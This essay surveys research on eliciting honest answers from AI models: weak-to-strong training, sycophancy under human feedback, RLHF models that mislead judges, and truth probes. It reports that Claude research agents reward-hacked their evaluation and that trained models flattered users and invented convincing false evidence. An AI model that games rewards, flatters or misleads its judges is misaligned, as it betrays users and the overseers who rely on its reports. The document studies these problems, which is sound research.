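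The main experiments used models related to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with simple fine-tuning | Change that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
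| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the replies themselves |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, which supports the view that training can draw out knowledge the trainers lack. The poor results on predicting human preferences are a serious exception, because developers use that task to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human preferences will probably work badly for systems far more capable than people.

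PGR can also make a result look better than it is, because it compares the student only with its supervisor. On the chess puzzles, fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

**Rewarding confidence.** On the language questions, most of the further improvement came from an extra term in the loss. Let *f* be the probability the student gives to "yes", *f*<sub>w</sub> the supervisor's probability, and *f̂* the student's own answer rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". If CE is the cross-entropy loss, the new loss is

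$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_{\text{w}}) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

The first term rewards the student for matching the supervisor, and the second for being confident in its own answer. Together they are equivalent to training the student towards the target (1 − *α*)*f*<sub>w</sub> + *αf̂*. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student leans towards "yes", so *f̂* is 1. With *α* at 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Training then strengthens the student's "yes", although the supervisor favoured "no". The weight *α* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student begins by learning from the supervisor alone.

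With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than simple fine-tuning for small students, which have less knowledge of their own to reinforce. The method also decided where to round the student's answers using the fact that half the correct answers in the test were "yes", a proportion real trainers might not know. The extra term also strengthens the student's own answers whether they are right or wrong.

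### How far students copy their supervisors' errors

With unlimited data, simple fine-tuning would teach the student to copy its supervisor exactly, mistakes included. In practice, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they began to fit the supervisor's errors, sometimes before they had seen all the training data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best point would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, but finding that point requires testing the student against correct answers.

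Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a student that is always right would agree with it on 70% of them, so a student that agrees on 80% must repeat some of the supervisor's mistakes. With simple fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence term reduced agreement, mainly because students repeated fewer mistakes.

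Larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

They then varied how easy the errors were to predict. They built supervisors that used only part of the information available to the student, so that the student could reproduce their answers exactly. These students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. When they replaced the errors with the same number of random ones, students were much more accurate than the labels they had learned from. This agrees with Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable mistakes.

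In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's opinion, so the student could copy the supervisor just by repeating it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with simple fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. The success of the main experiments therefore depended on the supervisor's errors being hard for the student to predict.

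### From easy questions to hard ones

The questions trainers can answer reliably tend to be easy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on easy questions is enough for a model to answer hard ones. They used school and university science questions, trivia that requires combining several facts, and math word problems. They ranked the questions by difficulty using several measures, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps.

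For each ranking, they gave a model either easy or hard questions with correct answers and tested it only on hard ones. They also tested it without any training questions. The share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

where each term is accuracy on the hard test questions. If a model scored 50% untrained, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, easy examples would have closed 80% of the gap. In their main experiments with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, the share was between 70% and 100%. For these results the model saw only eight or ten examples in its prompt.

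So few examples can hardly have taught the model university science. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge it already had, possibly by encouraging it to rely on an internal representation of truth. The model was not only learning the format, because trivial questions in the same format did not work as well. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones when people made more mistakes on the hard ones. In one test, easy examples were better once 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard answers were wrong.

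The transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. For university science questions, eighth-grade examples closed 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples closed 57%. Even with third-grade examples, the model's answers drew on knowledge beyond third-grade science.

On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found much less transfer. They fine-tuned models on easy puzzles with the correct moves and tested them on puzzles that are hard for people. The models did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Training on tens of thousands of easy puzzles may have adapted the models to easy puzzles in a way that ten examples would not. Chess may also be less suited to this kind of transfer.

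Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions during their original training. They also warn that their results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones. Experts had answered all the test questions, so a model could do well by predicting an expert's answers. The experiment shows that a model can answer questions above the level of its training questions, but not whether the model is reporting the truth or predicting what a better-informed person would say.

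### How closely the experiments resemble human trainers

Human errors may be easier to predict than the errors in the weak-to-strong experiments, because language models have seen far more of people's mistakes than the students had seen of smaller models' mistakes. Burns and colleagues accept that this may have made their results too optimistic. They hope that methods like the confidence term will help a student disagree with its supervisor. The term helped on a few tasks even when the question included the supervisor's opinion, but the average gain was small.

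**People had already written down the answers.** The models' pretraining text probably covered much of the material in the tests, including the simple science questions. A future system might have knowledge that it worked out itself and that nobody has written about, which could be harder to draw out. The picture experiment partly answers this objection, because the students had not seen any labels before training on the supervisor's. One still recovered 57.8% of the gap and the other 41.5%. But people can name what is in the pictures, so the experiment does not test knowledge that people lack.

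**Student and supervisor may share errors.** The language models in the weak-to-strong experiments had all learned from the same collection of text. If that text contains a common misconception, the supervisor's answers may confirm the student's own mistake, and the confidence term would then reinforce that mistake. Agreement between the two models can also overstate how much the student learned from the supervisor's errors, because the student may have learned some of the same errors from the text.

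The larger students disagreed with wrong labels, which shows that they did not share all their supervisors' mistakes. The supervisors probably made many of these mistakes because they were small models, and a larger model can recognise such errors. But size alone gives a model no reason to reject a misconception that both its trainers and its training text treat as true.

### Weak-to-strong results in 2025 and 2026

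*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on how well a student can do. The main ones come from the supervisor and from the training objective. The supervisor should be accurate and its confidence should match its accuracy, and training should stop before the student fits the supervisor's errors. Under certain assumptions, the student improves on the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree:

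$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \;\le\; \text{error}_{\text{supervisor}} - \text{disagreement}$$

Error here is the distance between a model's probabilities and the correct ones, and disagreement is the distance between the two models' probabilities. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has no disagreement, so it has no guaranteed gain. The guarantee fails without the assumptions, because a student can also disagree with its supervisor by being wrong where the supervisor is right.

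Researchers have also had some success with preferences, the task on which the 2023 students did worst. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters to label comparisons between answers for students with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and gave more weight to labels with higher confidence. Across four subjects, including baking and philosophy, a separate model preferred the students' answers to a baseline's 56.6% of the time on average, compared with 55.8% for an earlier weak-to-strong method and 53.9% for a method based on human labels. These differences in a model's preferences are small, and they don't show that the answers were more truthful.

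The largest reported gain came from AI systems doing the research. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%, using a student with 4 billion parameters and a supervisor with half a billion. Agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, then worked on the same problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

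The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a server that evaluated their methods. It also reports that the results vanished in production. A method that nearly closes the gap for one pair of small models may therefore be of little use elsewhere.

Anthropic says in its technical account that the agents sometimes engaged in reward hacking, raising the score without solving the intended problem, in ways the researchers had not anticipated. The company now sees the main difficulty as designing evaluations that agents can work towards without overfitting. It describes the agents as practical for problems whose results can be graded. Calculating PGR requires correct answers, so on questions that nobody can check, the agents could not use it to find out which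 of their methods had made a student more honest.

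## What changes when people judge answers instead of writing them

People can often recognise a correct answer that they could not have written. Someone who has forgotten the name of a film, for example, may know it as soon as a friend suggests it. A system trained on people's judgments of its answers, instead of on answers people wrote, can therefore end up giving better answers than its judges would have. But it is still limited by what the judges can check. When they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, they will approve some wrong ones, and training will reward the system for answers that only look right.

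### The change of objective

Developers usually turn people's judgments into a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Let *s*(*x*, *y*) be the score that the reward model gives to answer *y* to question *x*. The predicted probability that a person prefers *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub> is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2))}}$$

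A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the system to score higher, or have it produce several answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-*n* sampling). The averaging proof doesn't apply to either method.

A small calculation shows what the judge has to be able to do. Suppose a system is right in a share *p* of its attempts, and the judge approves right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. If the system gives only approved answers, its accuracy is

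$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

This is higher than *p* whenever *a* is greater than *b*, even if the judge could never have written a right answer. With *p* at 30% and *a* at 90%, accuracy rises to 79% if the judge approves one wrong answer in ten, but only to 39% if the judge approves six in ten. The formula treats *b* as fixed, but training changes which wrong answers the system produces, and *b* goes up if training favours convincing ones.

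### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early question-answering system that OpenAI trained in both ways. The researchers gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which it operated by writing commands to search, follow a link or quote a passage. It then wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons between model-written answers. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

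Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations and trained a reward model on the comparisons. For each new question, the best version of the system produced 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred its answers to those of the same model without this selection 68% of the time, so much of the system's success came from the judgments. The researchers note that one wouldn't expect imitation alone to exceed 50%, although a less noisy copy of the demonstrators might.

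The system's answers also beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, after the researchers removed the references from the system's answers. They consider this result less meaningful, partly because an answer's accuracy is hard to judge without references.

The judges considered an answer's coherence and usefulness as well as its accuracy, so none of these percentages measures truth. On accuracy alone, the system did only about as well as its demonstrators. The judges also checked whether the quoted passages supported the answer rather than researching the question themselves. Checking passages is easier and makes judges agree more often, but it rewards the system for quoting passages that judges find convincing, even if those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The researchers found that judges had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, and so didn't directly test whether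 the system made fewer of them.

TruthfulQA gives a more independent measure. The system's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, well below the scores of Lin and colleagues' human participant. In one answer, the system said that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. The system still did better than GPT-3, though some of that improvement probably came from the search engine and from instructions to use reliable sources, not from the change of objective.

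### Answers that follow the asker

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for it by having users introduce themselves as holding a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then ask a multiple-choice question on the subject. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view. Most of these questions have no plainly correct answer, so the results show that the models' answers depend on who is asking, but not that the models abandoned correct answers they would otherwise have given.

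In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) also used questions of fact to test five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and some then gave a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

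In another test, the researchers chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis of each poem while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake without correcting it. One could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" but discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's when the user did. It may have been adjusting its answer to match the user's belief, or it may have accepted the wrong attribution because the user had asked for an analysis and not for the author's name.

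Answers can also get worse depending on who asks. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on questions about facts and common misconceptions, varying the user's command of English, education and country of origin. Problems with accuracy, truthfulness and refusals were more common for users who had weaker English, had less education or came from outside the United States. Joshi and colleagues' idea of personas may explain this better than a tendency to seek approval, since a less educated user has no reason to prefer a wrong answer. In a model's training text, questions from writers like these users may tend to appear near less accurate answers, and a model that has learned this pattern would reproduce it.

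### What judges and reward models favour

To see whether human judgments encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a data set that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 rate each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. The judges therefore rewarded both truth and agreement, which causes a problem only when the user is wrong.

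The researchers then tested such cases with 266 misconceptions. They wrote short corrections and used a model to generate two other kinds of answer: longer corrections with explanations, and persuasive answers that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehoods above the short corrections 95% of the time. Detail may explain part of this gap, because the longer corrections usually scored higher than the falsehoods. But for the hardest misconceptions, the falsehoods scored higher than the longer corrections 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the longer corrections over the falsehoods, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

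These workers may have made mistakes because they did not know the answer. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so a preference for their own views does not explain the mistakes. Lack of knowledge may also explain the reward model's mistakes, since the researchers defined the hardest misconceptions as those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

Such errors affect the system's answers. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model they had told to be sycophantic, and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

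But training on judgments does not always increase sycophancy. In a separate test, choosing an ordinary model's answers by the same reward model's scores made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During its feedback training, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to review work more warmly when the user liked it. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this training began, so earlier stages must have contributed.

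### Where sycophancy enters training

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) helps to explain these mixed results. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at successive stages of training. They gave each version multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability it assigned to each option.

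They separate how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Let *â* be the model's own answer, *x* the option that the user names, *p*<sub>0</sub> the probabilities without the claim and *p<sub>s</sub>* the probabilities with it. The claim's push is

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

The first term is the lead of the model's own answer over *x* before the model sees the claim. The model can switch to *x* only if the push is at least as large as that lead. If the model gives its own answer 80% and the user's option 10%, the lead is about 2.1. If it gives them 45% and 30%, the lead is about 0.4. A push of 1 could change the model's answer in the second case but not in the first.

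Training after the base stage made these leads two to twenty times larger, but changed accuracy on most of the question sets by only a few points. As a result, released models switched answers less often than their base models when the claim came with the question, even though the claim affected them no less. A model that rarely changes its answers may just be confident, which also makes it harder to correct when it is wrong.

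Base models, which are trained before anyone judges their answers, already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. This fits Perez and colleagues' finding, as Yao and colleagues report it, that large base models already agreed with users and that feedback training neither increased nor reduced this agreement. But some of the effect was not deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which is not a recommendation, shifted the models' answers at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer was B.

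The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training gave them up more often than its base model did, and the released models dropped between 6% and 52% of even the fifth they held most firmly. When the user named an alternative, these models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. For several of them, how firmly they had held the answer made little difference. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence should switch less often when it is more confident.

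This compliance was already present after the first round of fine-tuning, on example answers, so it did not come only from human judgments. In the Tülu 3 family, models complied most often at that stage and less often after training on preferences, while in the OLMo 2 family the rate rose at every stage. Training on judgments can therefore make models more or less compliant than imitation does, depending on the details of training. These were small models, mostly of seven to eight billion parameters, that answered with a single letter, so the figures may not hold for larger systems that reason before they answer.

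Other recent measurements depend on what researchers count. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test on medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a change from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. According to *SWAY* (2026), Shaikh and colleagues found much more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and still more when they wrote in the first person. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and note that none of this research tests whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

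Similar answers can also have different causes inside a model, so counting how often a model agrees with people gives little idea of why it does so. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the answers identified the kind 57.8% of the time, whereas the model's activations separated all three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward.

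### Judges who approve more wrong answers

If training favours convincing answers, people should approve more wrong answers after training than before it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to score higher on a reward model. They started with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to imitate people's answers and arguments, so comparing the model before and after RLHF also compares learning from imitation with learning from judgments.

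The model answered questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had the full text and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. One version of the experiment used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. A third experiment used programming problems, and students had ten minutes to judge each program. In training, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which stood in for the checks that people usually make.

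| Experiment | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more of the answers, but accuracy hardly changed in any of the experiments. In the first experiment, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, so they had not become careless. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence, including quotations with precise economic figures. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less.

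However, the reading experiments had a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the text that the questions were about. The model being trained saw only an opening section, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too short to settle the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The model was right about half the time both before and after training, no better than guessing between two options. In a rerun, it answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

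Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, full texts for both the model and the reward model, and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but their control test only partly supports this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, the newer model learned little, yet its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't improve, but something else about the older setup must have contributed to the fall in accuracy. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, though they found that the setup had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

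Wen and colleagues respond in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say they deliberately withheld the text from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long article either. That fairly describes many real judges, but it doesn't explain why the model that writes the answers should lack the text. They defend that only by saying that cutting off long inputs is common. The human results still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But since the model usually couldn't have known the right answer, the results don't show that it knew the answer and gave the judge a different one.

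### Separating a fitted answer from an ignorant one

The two studies cover half of an experiment that could tell these apart. It would vary separately what the system can read and what the judge behind its rewards can read:

| | Judge reads the whole story | Judge can't read the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| System reads the whole story | Chandna and colleagues: accuracy rose to 72% | Neither study |
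| System reads only the opening | Neither study | Wen and colleagues: accuracy stayed near 50% |

The top right-hand cell is the important one because the system there has information that its judge lacks. Suppose the first half of a story suggests that the butler broke a vase, and the second half reveals that it was the cat. Researchers could train two copies of a model on many such stories, giving both copies the full text. One copy's judges would also read the full text, while the other's would read only the first half. If the first copy learns to blame the cat and the second learns to blame the butler, the difference can't come from what the model could read or understand.

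Training might instead have taught the second copy to ignore the second half of every story, which would also be a kind of ignorance. The researchers could check this by asking it to continue the story. If it blames the butler when asked but then writes that the owner shuts the cat out of the room, it is still using information that its answer leaves out.

Even this would show only that a system learns to predict its judge when the judge rewards wrong answers. Developers worried about a human simulator would try to keep such mistakes out of the training data. To imitate this, the researchers would train the second copy only on stories whose two halves point to the same culprit, so that no judge rewarded a wrong answer. They would then test it on stories with a twist. A system that still blamed the butler would have learned to predict the judge from correct judgments alone, while one that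 blamed the cat would support the optimists.

Tests for sycophancy measure how much answers shift toward the views of the person asking, so they can't replace this experiment. A human simulator predicts what the person whose judgments determined its rewards would approve, and that person may not be the one asking. If that person is a strict examiner, the simulator will contradict mistaken users and appear free of sycophancy, but it will still repeat the examiner's own mistakes.

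## Whether a model's knowledge can be told apart from what people would say

Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on answers alone can't guarantee an honest system, but their proof doesn't cover methods that examine the inside of the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. If some pattern in the activations tracks whether a statement is true, a probe could detect it, and developers would not have to trust the model's answers. However, a pattern that tracks what most people believe would look the same on every statement that most people get right. A test can distinguish the two patterns only if it includes statements that most people get wrong, and many tests so far have not included any.

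### Contrast-consistent search

Probes usually learn from statements that people have labelled true or false, so they can also learn people's mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

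For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the model's activations for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the answer word itself. To remove it, they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a probe that turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. If *p*<sup>+</sup> is the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*<sup>−</sup> the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

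$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gave both texts 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. Averaging 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 gives 0.85, so the probe's answer is "yes".

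The loss is also zero for a probe that gives every true text 0 and every false text 1. CCS therefore sorts texts into two groups without showing which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues labeled the groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. They describe a way to make this choice that, in principle, needs no labeled examples.

They tested CCS on ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. These are the averages for five models:

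| Method | Accuracy | Typical variation between wordings of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% | 6.9 points |
| Asking the model, adjusted so that it gives each answer half the time | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

CCS did better than direct questioning in four of the five models. The gap between CCS and the probe trained on labels shows that the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

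Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with questions and false answers. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on the same model, at 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused UnifiedQA. The result is therefore not clear evidence that a model keeps its knowledge when it is led to answer falsely.

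Truth and human belief rarely differ in these tests. Most readers can tell whether a film review is positive, so a probe that predicted readers' answers would do about as well as one that tracked the truth. The researchers also note that they did not test models that were actively lying.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features of a model other than truth to be consistent in the way CCS requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no feature of a question can be. Let *h*(*q*) be 1 or 0 for each question *q*, according to any rule at all. Then define a probe by

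$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q)$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. For example, if *h* is 1 when the question has an even number of words, the probe answers "yes" to those questions and "no" to the rest, with a loss of zero. Whether most people would answer "yes" is another such rule. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss.

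The theorems do not show that CCS will find a useless probe, because a simple probe can only read features that the activations represent in a suitable form, and which of these it finds depends on how prominent they are. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model.

In the first experiment, a random half of the film-review prompts had the word "Banana" added, and the other half had "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some of them perfectly. Two simpler methods that don't use labels also found the added words. One groups activations into clusters, and the other, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which they vary most.

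In the next experiment, the researchers replaced the random words with a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was therefore independent of whether the review was actually positive. All three methods mostly recovered Alice's opinion and failed to recover the review's actual sentiment. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have been detecting a belief. Each text ended with an answer, so a probe could do equally well by detecting whether that answer matched the word in the sentence about Alice.

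Matching words can't explain the results of a third experiment, because Alice had not yet given an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her sorting other texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, as Alice would have done, but were accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct answer in this experiment.

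These results are stronger evidence against the search methods than against the idea that a model represents the truth. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, and a plot of the activations for Alice's explicit opinions showed groups for her opinion and, within them, smaller groups for the review. The activations contained the information, but finding it required correct labels, which trainers don't have for questions that nobody can check.

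Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency tests would rule out false candidates, since a model's representation of someone's beliefs could be just as consistent as its representation of the facts. Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and choose between. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the difficulty to CCS's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after removing the one between "Yes" and "No" texts.

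The choice of prompt also affects what is prominent. On TruthfulQA, where truth and common belief often differ, methods that don't use labels did poorly with a plain prompt but better when Farquhar and colleagues added an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. This may be a sensible prompt for people who already know the questions are about myths, but the methods provide no basis for choosing it.

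### Probes that fail on the word "not"

Labels do not guarantee that a probe learns the truth either. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, using a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. They then tested the probes on statements about a subject left out of training, and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover the three layers they examined:

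| Test statements | Original | Negated | Negated, after training on the originals and on negations about the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so most of the probes in the middle column did worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would be right on about 18% of negated facts, because that is how often it was wrong on the originals. The scores suggest that negation changed the probes' outputs somewhat, but much less than it would if the probes tracked what is true.

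CCS did no better on these statements. Its probes had a loss close to zero, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers, they gave ordinary statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones one below 0.04. They had learned to detect negation, even though the researchers had tried to remove that difference beforehand.

The tests do not separate truth from belief, because statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" are both true and widely believed. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this is hard to avoid when training with labels. Trainers need statements they can label with confidence, and these are mostly statements on which informed people agree. A probe could learn to detect whether a statement is "true and commonly believed", or whether most Westerners believe it, and still score well. Mistakes in the labels would favour a probe that follows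 belief, just as they favour a human simulator.

Removing the labels does not solve this, even if a method checks every rule of probability. Let *x* be a statement and *B* the claim that people commonly believe it. Then

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } B) + \Pr(\text{not } x, \text{ or not } B) = 1$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as coherent as a probe for truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann add that even an accurate probe may not be reading what the model believes. They imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person can forecast prices perfectly by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own predictions. They argue that a pattern in a model counts as a belief only if the model also uses it for its task and the pattern can be wrong.

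### Models trained to make Bob's mistakes

Testing probes on false answers requires a model that gives them even though it has the information to answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight existing models on each of twelve data sets. Each quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice". When the prompt contains "Bob", the model makes a systematic mistake, such as taking the largest city in a region to be its capital or accepting a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

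The researchers trained probes on the activations from Alice's prompts, using only the easiest quarter of the questions, such as sums with small numbers. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name in the prompt. A probe could fit the training data by tracking either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. These two kinds of probe give different results on Bob's questions, so the experiment has the same structure as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

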